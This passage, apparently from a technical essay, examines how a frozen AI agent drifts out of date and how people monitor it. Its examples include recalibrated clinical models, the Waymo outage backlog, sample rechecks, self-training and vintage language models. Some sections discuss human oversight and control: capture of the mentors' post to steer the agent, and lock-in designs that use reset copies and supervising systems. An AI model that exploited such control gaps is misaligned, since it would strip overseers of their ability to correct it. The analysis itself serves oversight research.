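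| Uncertain region | More letters fall near the classifier's boundary | Harmful changes push letters towards the boundary |

These methods all give the same result in the two countries, although one agent is wrong 5% of the time and the other 7%. Solozobov points out that estimates based on average confidence tend to be too optimistic after a rule change, when the office most needs them to be accurate. They are still useful for input shifts, where their assumptions are more plausible.

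### Models that hospitals have followed for years

Hospitals offer some of the best evidence on fixed models because they often use the same formula for years and later record who fell ill or died. A clinical prediction model uses a patient's details to estimate the probability of such an event. Researchers judge the model's discrimination, or how well it ranks patients by risk, using AUROC. They also judge its calibration, or how closely the predicted risks match the actual rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 10% of the patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the event.

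A model can rank cases correctly and still give the wrong probabilities. If it doubles everyone's predicted risk, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but every prediction is wrong. Likewise, an agent that asks when its estimated chance of error passes a threshold could rank letters perfectly from least to most doubtful and still ask about far too few of them, because its estimates are too low.

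In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis and colleagues built seven models from 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested them on patients from the next nine years. Discrimination held up in all seven, but they overpredicted risk. The overprediction grew over time in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and the neural network. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023), Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues add that the AUROC stayed around 0.75 while the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

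Van Calster and colleagues also describe EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery. Researchers compared its predictions with the outcomes of 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Actual deaths fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. Patients became older, and surgeons may have accepted riskier cases because care had improved. Someone who saw only the patients' details would have concluded that surgery was becoming more dangerous.

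Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied a Veterans Affairs score that estimates the chance of hospital admission or death within 90 days. They applied its fixed formula to 27.8 million yearly records of 7.2 million veterans, with scores from 2016 to 2020. Among the highest-scoring tenth of patients, the share who were later admitted or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which added an estimated 18,288 false alarms. They found no significant drift before the COVID-19 pandemic.

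Their figures also show why overall accuracy is a poor measure to monitor. Accuracy was 89.87% in both the first year and the last, because correct alarms fell from 1.82% to 1.42% of all patients while correct all-clears rose from 88.05% to 88.45%. These changes happened partly because the share of patients who had the event fell from 3.8% to 3.0%.

Stable summary figures can hide a change in the inputs as well as worse predictions. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) followed a classifier that looks for 14 findings in chest X-rays, using 239,235 images from Ontario taken between 2016 and 2020. The classifier's AUROC hardly changed during the first wave of COVID-19, but a test on the images and the classifier's outputs detected a shift after some delay. The researchers used a language program to extract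 the correct answers from radiologists' reports, and they warn that drift can make such automatic labels unreliable. Scoring against a fixed list of findings also doesn't penalize a classifier for missing a disease that is not on the list.

Drift is not always harmful. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) found that calibration shifted in models for sepsis and delirium without reducing their clinical usefulness. None of the records with dated results spans much more than a decade, and all concern narrow predictions that a hospital can later check. A pension agent's letters and actions are harder to check. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues for routine checks but acknowledges that its framework does not yet cover agents or language models.

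### Late outcomes, and outcomes the agent has shaped

Solozobov uses the term "blind period" for the time between making a decision and learning whether it was right. In card fraud it lasts days or weeks, until customers report charges they did not make, and in medicine it can last years. If the second pension office learns of the agent's mistakes only from an audit two years later, the agent will have answered 400 more letters wrongly by then.

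*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) measured the effect of such delays. In the simulation, a classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and no input monitor gave a reliable signal. A detector that compared predictions with outcomes raised an alarm soon after the decline began if the outcomes arrived at once. If they arrived a week late, the alarm came several steps late, with each step lasting about 1.7 days. With delays of months or years, which are realistic in mental health care, the simulation ended before the detector raised an alarm.

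Early, partial outcomes can shorten the wait. Sanderink studied a model that ranks shares by their expected returns over 20 trading days. In historical simulations, a monitor that compared the rankings with returns before the 20 days were over raised alarms a median of 25 trading days earlier than a measure based on complete results. The test covered at most 100 shares, and the ranking model had missed its performance target. The pension office could count the new awards that its accounts department queries in the first three months, but it would have to check that early queries predict later findings of error.

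An agent's own actions can also change the outcomes used to judge its predictions. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 30% risk of a heart attack, and doctors respond with a treatment that halves it. About 15 have a heart attack instead of 30, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. If the hospital then lowers the model's risk estimates, the next patients may not get the treatment. Van Calster and colleagues note that nobody observes what would have happened without the treatment. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* predicts the same problem for T-MACS, a heart-risk formula, because using it changes both the patients and how their details relate to their outcomes.

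A mistake can also look correct because it keeps people from seeing the evidence against it. For example, nobody reads the letters that would show that the pensioner the agent recorded as dead is alive. Similarly, if investigators check only the claims the agent flags, they never learn how much fraud it misses.

### Rechecking a sample on a schedule

The office can avoid many of these problems if mentors regularly decide a random sample of letters from scratch. The mentors don't have to wait for an outcome, and the agent's actions can't distort their decisions if they see the original letter and not the agent's reply.

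Some researchers have tried to reduce this work. *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) proposes collecting right answers only after a test that doesn't use them raises an alarm. In the second country, the test would have nothing to detect, so mentors might never check. Sethi and Kantardzic object that constant checking wastes effort on models that turn out to be stable, and estimate that having people label 0.5% of all tweets would cost $50,000 a day. Checking would cost much less for a pension office that receives 10,000 letters a year.

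Suppose the office knows from tests before deployment that the agent's error rate is 5%, and wants to notice a rise to 7%. With the same 5% significance and 80% power as before, it needs about

n = (1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.84 × √(0.07 × 0.93))² / (0.07 − 0.05)² ≈ 1,030

rechecked letters. It then expects about 52 errors if nothing has changed and 72 if the rate has risen, and it raises an alarm at 66 or more. If it has to estimate the original rate from a sample of the same size, it needs about 2,200 letters in each.

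| Error rate rises from 5% to | Letters to recheck | Time at 20 letters a week |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | about 3,930 | nearly 4 years |
| 7% | about 1,030 | 1 year |
| 10% | about 185 | 9 weeks |

Mentors' mistakes raise these numbers. If a mentor wrongly decides 3% of letters, independently of the agent, and each letter has two possible answers, the mentor and the agent disagree on 7.7% of letters before the rise and 9.6% after it. The office then needs about 1,680 letters instead of 1,030.

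Checking 20 letters a week costs 1,040 units a year at the earlier price of 1 unit per question. The rise to 7% adds 200 errors a year, which cost 20,000 units. If such a rise happens once in ten years, the checks over that decade cost about as much as six months of the extra errors.

The office can often find the problem sooner if it sorts the checked letters into groups. In the second country, all the new errors are in the 2% of letters from people aged 65 or 66. After ten weeks, the mentors will have checked about four of these letters and found all four wrong. At the usual error rate, that would happen by chance about once in 160,000 tries. Kore and colleagues similarly saw that results for individual X-ray findings were noisier than the averages but moved more. Sorting works only if the office records the feature that matters, and it may not do so for a new treaty.

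The sample also has to match the letters now arriving. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that checks 90 men and 10 women each month, its former mix of patients. Suppose the program is wrong about 7 of the 90 men and 2 of the 10 women, an error rate of 9%. If the hospital's patients become 90% women, the true rate rises to about 19%, but the rate in the sample stays at 9%. The office can avoid this problem by drawing its sample at random from each week's letters. It also needs a fixed reference, as it does for the letters themselves, so it should compare each result with the original 5%.

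Fresh decisions by mentors can reveal a change only if the mentors know about it. A mentor who hasn't heard about the new pension age will approve the agent's mistakes, and so will one who learned the job by reading the agent's old replies. Doctors who see the same symptoms may prescribe the same drug as the model for the resistant infection, so the clinic also has to follow some of its patients to find out whether they recover.

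## When most of what arrives is unfamiliar

Suppose the office keeps its original letters as a fixed reference, the detector flags new letters that differ from them, and the agent asks a mentor about every flagged letter. If the world keeps drifting, the detector will eventually flag most of the post, and the mentors will not have time to answer.

### How soon the mentors fall behind

Suppose a national pension office receives 10,000 letters a day, and its mentors can answer 600 questions a day. Its detector scores each letter on the one feature from the earlier example, whose average moves by 0.01 standard deviations a year. It flags any letter that scores higher than 95% of the original letters did.

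| Year | Questions a day | Questions as a multiple of what the mentors can answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 600 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 740 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2,600 | 4.3 |
| 200 | 6,400 | 10.6 |
| 300 | 9,100 | 15.2 |

In year 10, the mentors receive only about 12 more questions a day than they can answer, but the unanswered questions stay in the queue and the daily shortfall grows. By the end of year 20, about 300,000 questions are waiting, which is 500 days of the mentors' work. A provisional payment that the office designed to cover a few weeks then has to last well over a year.

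Hiring more mentors delays the point at which questions exceed what they can answer. With twice as many mentors, that happens in year 47, and with ten times as many, in year 190. By year 300 the office would need 15 times its original staff. People would then be deciding nine letters in ten, and the agent would mostly be sorting the post.

### When many agents ask at once

A queue can also form within hours. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* describes how the company's driverless taxis there responded. The cars treat a junction with dark traffic lights as one where everyone stops and takes turns, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at about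 the same time that a backlog formed, and the delayed replies added to congestion on already overloaded streets. Waymo paused the service and told its cars to pull over.

Waymo said at a hearing in March 2026 that about 70 people are on duty at any time to help its whole fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that the fleet had more than 2,500 cars, or roughly 36 for each person on duty. That is enough people if cars rarely ask for help and do so at different times. But if 700 cars ask in the same minute and each answer takes a minute, the last car waits ten minutes. Emergency services also had trouble getting through. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers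 called the company 31 times and that emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold.

In January 2026, a Waymo lawyer refused to tell regulators how many cars had stalled while waiting for confirmation, calling the number a trade secret, according to SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026). Public hearings later revealed that Waymo's cars had stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times on the day of the disruption, and that people had to clear about 60 of them by hand, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises a review of public records by the magazine Fast Company. The cause is still partly in doubt. CBS News reports that the mobile network failed and cut cars off from their operators. Waymo's own account does not mention this. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune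 that the cars' software did not seem to be at fault. He blamed the company for being unable to help so many cars at once and for not suspending the service sooner. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculates that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could have added to the delays caused by the staff shortage.

The case shows that a single event can make all copies of an agent start asking questions, so an office cannot plan its staffing as if the questions arose independently. It also shows that a fallback can do harm when many copies use it at once, because a row of stopped cars can block a fire engine where one would only be a nuisance. The lights failed in an afternoon, however, so this is not a case of slow drift, and the cars already had a rule for dark signals, which they usually applied correctly.

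Slow drift does make a surge like this take longer to clear. In year 0, the pension office's mentors can answer 100 more questions a day than they receive. If a new law suddenly causes 1,000 extra questions, they clear the backlog in ten days. By year 8, the agent asks 588 questions on an ordinary day, leaving room for only 12 more, so the same surge takes nearly three months to clear.

### Asking fewer questions

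The office can reduce the number of questions the agent asks without changing its weights. But the founders froze the weights to preserve the agent's purposes, and its conduct also depends on when it asks and what it does with the answers, so each way of reducing the questions changes some of that conduct.

#### Raising the threshold

From year 9, the office could raise the threshold just enough to keep the agent to 600 questions a day. It would have to raise it by 0.01 a year, as fast as the letters drift. The detector would then flag the same share of letters every year, so the office could no longer detect the drift from the number of questions. By year 300, the agent would decide alone on letters that score up to 4.56 standard deviations above the original average, a level that only about 1 in 380,000 of the original letters exceeded.

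Whether this is a bad bargain depends on how often the agent gets the extra letters wrong. In year 100 the detector flags 2,600 letters a day, so a threshold that allows 600 questions leaves 2,000 letters to the agent. If it gets 2.5% of them wrong, it makes 50 errors a day, which cost 5,000 units at the earlier prices. Asking about all 2,000 would cost 2,000 units, so under Chow's rule the office should hire more mentors. If the agent gets only 0.5% wrong, the errors cost 1,000 units and the questions are not worth asking.

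The office can find out which is true with almost no extra work by having the agent write down its own answer before it asks, then comparing that answer with the mentor's. If the two agree on all of 299 randomly chosen flagged letters, the office can be 95% confident that the agent is wrong on fewer than 1% of such letters, assuming the mentors are right. The agent asks that many questions in half a day. Waymo likewise decided that its confirmation checks, which date from the early days of the service, were too cautious for its current scale. Its record of 7,000 crossings gives that decision some support.

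Raising the deferral threshold does not change the agent's weights, but it makes the agent decide many cases alone that its founders expected it to refer to people.

#### Asking about types of case

The agent could also group similar letters and ask one question about each group. Suppose the 2,600 flagged letters a day in year 100 fall into 200 types, and a ruling on a type takes the mentors as long as 50 ordinary questions. The rulings would take 17 days of the mentors' time, after which the agent could apply them from its notes. Waymo adopted a similar remedy after the power cut and now sends its whole fleet information about an outage, so that each car has less need to ask for itself.

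A wrong ruling on a type of letter affects everyone in that group until somebody overturns it, while errors in single letters fall on different people and end with the letter. If mentors get 3% of their decisions wrong, they make about 78 errors a day whether they decide 2,600 letters one by one or rule on 200 types of 13 letters each. The agent also has to assign each letter to the right type, and a model with no feature for treaties would file the widow's treaty claim under ordinary claims.

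Some flagged letters don't need a mentor. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* that different kinds of unfamiliarity call for different responses. For example, a question about yesterday's news needs a search, and a twenty-digit multiplication needs a calculator. They propose a system that diagnoses why an input is unfamiliar, chooses a response and checks the result. This would shorten the mentors' queue if the diagnosis is right, but the diagnosis is itself a judgement about unfamiliar material.

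Over a century, the rulings accumulate, and the agent increasingly uses its unchanged weights to read and apply rules that later mentors wrote.

#### Renewing the reference

A third option is to replace the stored original letters with recent ones and reset the threshold from those. Each replacement brings the number of questions back to 500 a day. To stay within the mentors' capacity, the office would have to replace the letters about every nine years, or 33 times by year 300. By then, a detector that measures distance from the reference in every direction would flag a letter from the founders' time as unfamiliar.

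Renewal also makes the detector classify letters as familiar without making the model any better at answering them. The office could instead add new letters to the reference one type at a time, after the agent has passed the 299-letter test on that type. It would have to repeat the test regularly, since a rule change can make the agent wrong about letters it used to handle correctly. It should also keep the original sample to measure total drift, but no longer use it to trigger questions.

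Updating the reference sample leaves the agent's weights unchanged but replaces its original standard for when to be careful with one set by whoever chooses the new sample.

### Retraining in small steps

If the agent gets too many of the new letters wrong, asking for help less often will not fix the problem, and the office may have to retrain it. Retraining normally needs new examples labeled with the right answers, which are expensive. Gradual self-training avoids that expense by retraining the model in small steps on its own answers.

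A simple example shows how this can work. Claims score between 0 and 2 on some feature, changes of address score between 4 and 6, and the model separates them at 3. Both groups move up by 0.5 a year. After seven years claims score between 3.5 and 5.5, so an unchanged model takes every claim for a change of address. Retraining on the model's own answers at that point would only teach it the same mistake. If the office retrains every year, this happens instead:

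1. After one year, claims score between 0.5 and 2.5 and changes of address between 4.5 and 6.5. The old cut-off of 3 still labels every letter correctly.
2. The office trains a new model on those labels. It puts the cut-off in the middle of the gap between the groups, at 3.5.
3. The new model labels the next year's letters, and the process repeats.

The cut-off follows the letters for as long as they move this way, without anyone supplying the right answers. The second step depends on regularization, which limits the size of the weights and so pushes the cut-off away from the letters on both sides. Without it, the cut-off could stay at 3, because a model's predictions always match the labels it produced.

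Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, tried this on portraits of American high-school students. They trained a model to tell male from female students in photographs from 1905 to 1935. It was 98% accurate on other photographs from those years, but 75% accurate on photographs from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later photographs raised this to 77%. Self-training in small steps through 14,000 unlabelled photographs from the years between raised it to 84%, recovering a little over a third of the lost accuracy. Without regularization, the gradual method also reached only 77%.

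#### How errors build up

Each step can pass on the mistakes of the step before. Kumar and colleagues prove a limit on the model's loss, a measure that is never smaller than its error rate. After T steps the loss is at most

β^(T+1) × (α₀ + sampling error), with β = 2 / (1 − ρR).

Here α₀ is the loss at the start, ρ is how far inputs can move in one step, and 1/R is the margin that the model tries to keep between its cut-off and the data. The limit holds only if inputs move by less than the margin at each step, some simple classifier does well at every step, and the share of each category stays the same. Since β is at least 2, the limit at least doubles with every step. If a model starts with a loss of 0.1%, the limit passes 100% by the ninth step, even without the sampling error, and guarantees nothing after that.

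They also construct a case in which the loss doubles every two steps, even with unlimited unlabelled data, so a loss of 0.1% can reach 50% within 20 steps. Under the stronger assumption that each category forms a round, bell-shaped cloud, they show that a model that starts nearly optimal can become optimal for the final data, given unlimited data along the way.

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, prove a limit that grows much more slowly. They first show that a classifier's error can differ between two years by at most a constant times the distance between the two years' data. They then add up these differences along the whole path, together with the error from using a finite sample at each step. With n letters per step and an average distance of Δ between steps, the final error is at most of the order of

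ε₀ + TΔ + T/√n + 1/√(nT),

where ε₀ is the error at the start. The first three terms show how errors accumulate, and the last one shrinks as more steps bring in more data. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms, so it cannot give exact figures, but it can show the scale. If the constants were 1, Δ were 0.0005 a year and the office retrained each year on 3.65 million letters, the limit after 100 years would be about 10%. After 1,000 years it would pass 100%. Kumar and colleagues' worst case is still possible, and if both results apply to it, the data in it must move far enough to make TΔ large.

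Whether gradual self-training helps also depends on the kind of drift. Kumar and colleagues found that it did not help when a new kind of image gradually made up a larger share of the data, because each new image was far from the old ones. A rise in treaty claims from 1% of the post one year to 2% the next would be that kind of drift. Self-training also cannot teach the model a new rule. A model that still uses the old pension age of 65 will label letters from 66-year-olds accordingly, and training on those labels will teach it the old age again. More generally, Wang, Liu and colleagues explain that retraining can add to the weights only information that its data contain.

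The mentors' answers contain some of that information. At 600 a day, they come to about 219,000 a year, and the office could mix them with the model's own labels. But flagged letters are a biased sample, so the office would also need mentors to answer some letters that the agent did not flag.

#### What retraining changes

Retraining changes the weights, which is what the founders wanted to prevent. The change may be hard to notice because each version differs only slightly from the one before. If each version disagrees with the previous one on 0.5% of letters, the hundredth could disagree with the original on up to half of them. The office should therefore compare every new version with the frozen original on the same letters, as well as with the previous version. Disagreement on new letters doesn't show which version is right, so mentors would have to decide a sample of those letters themselves.

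A compromise is to keep the model frozen and retrain only a small classifier that takes its features as input. This leaves the model's other behavior unchanged, but the classifier can use only features that the original training produced.

The office could also retire the agent and build a successor. This is the largest change, but everyone can see it happen. The founders can plan for it by deciding in advance which tests a successor must pass, and the office can keep the old model available to consult.

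### Who answers after centuries

All these remedies rely on mentors, and what mentors consider normal changes too. Suppose a mentor works for 30 years and takes the letters of her first year as normal. By the time she retires, the average has moved by 0.3 standard deviations, and the share of letters that look odd to her has risen from 5% to about 9%. Her successor takes that year's letters as normal, and the share falls back to 5%. After ten generations the average has moved by three standard deviations, and no mentor has seen more than a tenth of the change. Ecologists use the term "shifting baseline" for the same kind of change in what people regard as a normal state of nature.

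The office can measure this if the first mentors leave behind a few hundred decided cases, with their reasons and the law at the time. Each new mentor decides the same cases without seeing the old answers. If new mentors disagree with the old ones on 2% of the cases in year 30 and on 30% in year 200, the office can see how far the mentors have moved, but it still has to work out whether the later mentors have lost something or learned something.

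Mentors have to pass on their authority as well as their knowledge. The agent needs to know whose answers to accept after its first mentors die, and over three centuries the mentors' office may merge with another, change its name or move to another country. If mentors change every 30 years and each handover has a 5% chance of going wrong, for example because nobody qualified is available or the wrong person takes over, the chance that all ten handovers over that time go well is about 60%. Someone who gains control of the mentors' post can direct the agent without changing its weights.

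That person's influence grows as the world drifts. In year 0 the agent asks about 5% of its letters and decides the other 95% from its own training. In year 300 it asks about 91%, if the office has found enough mentors. So if founders freeze a model to keep control of its purposes, but also tell it to defer whenever it meets something unfamiliar, their successors eventually make most of the decisions.

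### An original copy as the mentor

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*, describe a design that keeps the mentor from changing. They argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could take over all the work an institution needs to survive, would make it possible to build institutions that pursue fixed goals for millions of years. Computers can store a digital mind with error correction and in many places, so its contents need not decay. But a working system has to keep learning about the world, and that learning might change its goals. They propose several safeguards:

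- When a situation is new and the right action is uncertain, or the stakes are high, the institution starts a fully reset copy of the original mind and tells it only what it needs to judge the case.
- It starts several copies and briefs them in different ways, so that the result depends less on how any one of them learned the facts. The copies then discuss the answer, and some can advise on how to brief the others.
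- It resets working systems often. Where a task needs long experience, other systems with less exposure supervise the one that does it and stop it from doing anything catastrophic.
- It removes random changes by majority vote among systems with slightly different backgrounds.

This would solve the pension office's staffing problem, because the office could run as many copies as its computers allowed. It would also keep successors from taking over the mentor's role. But if the copies come from the agent itself, they share its gaps. If five copies each make mistakes 10% of the time, independently of one another, their majority vote is wrong in about 0.9% of cases. If all five make the same mistakes, the vote is wrong in 10% of cases. Copies that have no feature for treaties would vote to approve the widow's claim as an ordinary one unless somebody told them about the treaty.

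The briefing is also a weak point, because after 300 years a reset mind knows nothing of what has happened since its training and has to rely on later systems or people to decide what is relevant. Briefings from several writers help only if the writers don't share blind spots. The procedure also starts only when a working system recognises that a situation is new, which current detectors often fail to do.

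Finnveden and colleagues make claims about what would be feasible and don't predict that anyone will do it. They assume developers will have learned to give an AI system the intended goals, which they say nobody can do yet. On that assumption, they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. They are less confident about systems whose values are spread across many habits and intuitions, as people's seem to be, because new experiences might shift those values.

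This makes it harder to divide the mentor's job. The office might want living experts to answer questions of fact and law, such as whether a treaty is in force, and the original copy to answer questions of purpose, such as whether to favour a widow when the rules are unclear. If facts and values are mixed in the model, a question of purpose may require knowledge that the copy lacks. And if the founders' purposes were mistaken, the original copy will repeat the mistake each time the office consults it.

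The copies may still disagree, or nobody may know what the original values imply. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a cautious institution could then keep its AI systems away from such inputs and accept a less than ideal but not catastrophic result. At the extreme, it could halt progress in philosophy, technology and society, so that fewer cases arise that the original values cannot settle. They note that this could threaten the institution's survival, for example by preventing it from leaving Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable. An institution would also need enormous power to stop the world from changing. A pension office has no such power, so its agent will have to deal with whatever letters people send.

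## Testing on models trained only on old text

The pension office can test how its agent might handle future change by using a vintage model, which is trained only on text up to a cutoff year. This works because archives record what happened after the cutoff. For example, a model with a cutoff of 1913 that reads documents from 1914 to 2025 in order encounters 112 years of change without being updated.

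### Why a modern model is a poor substitute

Telling a modern model to act as if it were 1914 would be cheaper than training a new one. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tried this with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They asked it to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 in the same style, and a separate program estimated the date of each continuation. The estimates peaked in the twenty-first century, even when the prompt contained twenty examples of period prose. GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, produced continuations whose estimated dates closely matched those of the real books. In up to 20% of their answers to other questions, the modern models added disclaimers such as "I am not familiar with x as of 1914", which a model can write only about something it learned from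 later text.

Newer models imitate the past much better. In *Chronologic*, a benchmark of questions about English writing from 1831 to 1930, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that the style of GPT-6 Astra's answers was only about four years off the target date on average. But the model's weights still contain knowledge from after that date. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, found signs of such knowledge when models predicted election winners from candidates' biographies. If the office rehearsed with a modern model, the agent might handle a "new" treaty well because the treaty was covered in its training data.

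### Surprisal after the cutoff

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a vintage model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They measured its surprisal, in bits per byte, on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a New York Times feature, and averaged the results by decade. Surprisal rose after the cutoff, most clearly for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. If letters behave the same way, the office can use surprisal to detect that its letters have moved away from the training data, but after a few decades it will no longer be able to tell how far.

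Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, ran a similar test on TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights and was trained on English text from 1700 to 1913. They collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the eighteenth to twenty-first centuries and scored several models on them. The table gives average surprisal, in bits per byte, for events before and after each model's cutoff.

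| Model | Cutoff | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM (London texts) | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 1.19 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 1.40 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
| talkie | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (modern) | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 1.42 |

Llama's surprisal stayed roughly flat across the three centuries, so later events are not inherently harder to predict. It jumped for events after 2023, which suggests that surprisal rises past the end of the training data in modern models much as it does in vintage ones, but there were only 38 such events.

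The test differs from a pension office's incoming letters in two ways. Modern Wikipedia editors described both the old and the new events, so the wording hardly changes with the date of the event, whereas real letters change in wording as well as content. The scored text also included the year of each event, so part of the rise may come from unfamiliar dates, which the office could detect with a simple date check.

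### A ramp that starts before the cutoff

In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained a Classical Chinese model with 983 million weights on 12,262 books selected as pre-1840 works. The test text was annals of the Qing dynasty that historians compiled between 1914 and 1927. The annals of some years are harder for every model to predict, so Liu divided the model's surprisal on each stretch of the annals by that of Qwen2.5-7B, a modern model. The last column shows the share of the test text's six-character sequences that also occur in the training text.

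| Years narrated | Surprisal relative to the modern model | Sequences also in the training text |
|---|---|---|
| 1770s | 0.88 | 17% (all years to 1820) |
| 1790s | 0.95 | 17% (all years to 1820) |
| 1820s | 1.04 | 13% |
| 1830s | 1.10 | 10% |
| 1840s | 1.20 | 9% |
| 1850s | 1.31 | 2–4% |
| Last years, to 1911 | 1.45 | 2–4% |

Liu calls this "a ramp, not a step". The rise begins before 1840 because the court chronicles that make up most of the later training text end in 1820, and officials didn't compile the next set until 1856. A model frozen in 2026 will similarly have read less about 2025 than about 2015, because people keep writing about a year long after it ends. The first letters it receives may therefore already be less familiar than its cutoff suggests.

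To test whether missing records caused the rise, Liu trained smaller models, with 294 million weights, on the same books with and without later material. The added material, mostly court records from the reigns after 1820, lengthened the training text by only 2.7%. Adding it lowered relative surprisal after 1840 from 1.33 to 1.16 times its level up to 1820, which removed about half of the excess. The extended model still had thinner coverage of the late period, and Qwen may know that period better than earlier ones. Liu does not say which accounts for the rest.

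Dividing by a modern model's surprisal makes the curve clear, but an agent alone in 2300 has no such model. It can compare new letters with a stored sample of the same kind, though the kinds of letters will change. Liu's small models suggest another way that needs no modern model. The surprisal of the model trained on text up to 1840 stayed within 2% of the extended model's for every decade up to the 1810s, then rose to 7% above it for the 1820s and 10% to 20% above it from the 1840s. Each model took about four hours to train on one processor. An office could train a small companion model every decade, with the same method and added recent text, and compare it with the first companion. The agent's weights would stay the same, but somebody would have to keep dated text and know how to repeat the training.

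### Wording and substance

The wording of a text can affect a model as much as its subject does. Luo and colleagues tested this on HellaSwag, a quiz in which a model chooses the most sensible ending to a short everyday scene. When they removed the scenes that required knowledge from after 1800, TypewriterLM's accuracy barely changed, from 36.1% to 36.2%. When they rewrote scenes in the prose of the 1800s, its accuracy rose to 40.0%. The rewriting lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, from 66.2% to 54.0%, and made no significant difference to talkie's.

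That experiment measured accuracy, but Liu's results show a similar effect on surprisal. An earlier version of the Chinese model was trained on text that in effect ended in 1644. For the years 1616 to 1643, its surprisal relative to Qwen was 1.04 on one chronicle and 1.27 on another. Both chronicles covered the same years, so the difference must come from the books or their sources. For the pension office, a change in how people write could look like decades of drift, while a new law in familiar wording might barely raise surprisal.

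One of Liu's small models was trained without any book labelled as Qing, which leaves about 380 years of later history to test it on, the longest span available. Its relative surprisal was already high on the annals for 1616 to 1643, before its cutoff, and barely rose at 1840. The test cannot show when the world became unfamiliar to the model, because the effects of changing books and changing periods can't be separated.

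### From an average to a single letter

These curves all average many texts, but the agent has to decide about one letter at a time. TypewriterLM's average rose by 0.37 bits per byte after its cutoff. Suppose the scores of individual descriptions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4, an invented figure. The AUROC for telling a later event from an earlier one would then be about 0.74, and a threshold that flagged 5% of the earlier events would miss about 76% of the later ones. The average of 100 descriptions would typically vary by only 0.04, so the rise would be easy to detect. An agent could therefore be sure that the letters it receives had changed overall and still be unable to tell which ones to refer.

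The curves also mix old knowledge with leaks, meaning later text that slipped into the training data:

- Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM could date the founding of Czechoslovakia to 1918. They traced this to a serial on American mineral resources, which their filter had dated by its first year, 1882.
- talkie has some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.
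- Liu's first corpus included the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, because the dating program mistook his surname for the Liang dynasty of 502 to 557. After a thorough cleaning, a search with markers that the cleaning had not used still found later material, including 2,741 notes by an editor of 1924.

Leaks lower the surprisal of later events, which makes detection look harder than it is, but they also make the model's answers about the later world look better than they should. Liu warns that none of the tests on the model would reveal the remaining notes. Luo and colleagues asked models about 1,744 events, and TypewriterLM's best version gave correct details beyond the question for only 0.6% of events after its cutoff. However, it did so for only 20.3% of events before its cutoff. Since the model recalled little of what it had certainly read, the test may also have missed much of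 what leaked.

### Whether the models decline

Luo and colleagues asked each model whether it knew about an event and, if so, to explain it, which gave the model a chance to say no. But their scoring gave zero both to models that admitted ignorance and to models that invented an answer, so the results don't show how often each happened. Surprisal doesn't show whether a model will admit ignorance either, since Chen and colleagues found that small models assign low probability to invented history without expressing more doubt about it.

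*Chronologic* comes closer. It has 866 questions, and the right answer to 62 of them is "insufficient information". In one, a model must state the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna from the viewpoint of a 1924 radio textbook, though engineers had no such antenna until the 1940s. Underwood and colleagues report results on these 62 questions only combined with 172 others on knowledge and inference. On the combined set, talkie's chat version scored 22.6 out of 100 and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1. Answering "insufficient information" every time would have scored about 26, so talkie's score is weak evidence about its judgement.

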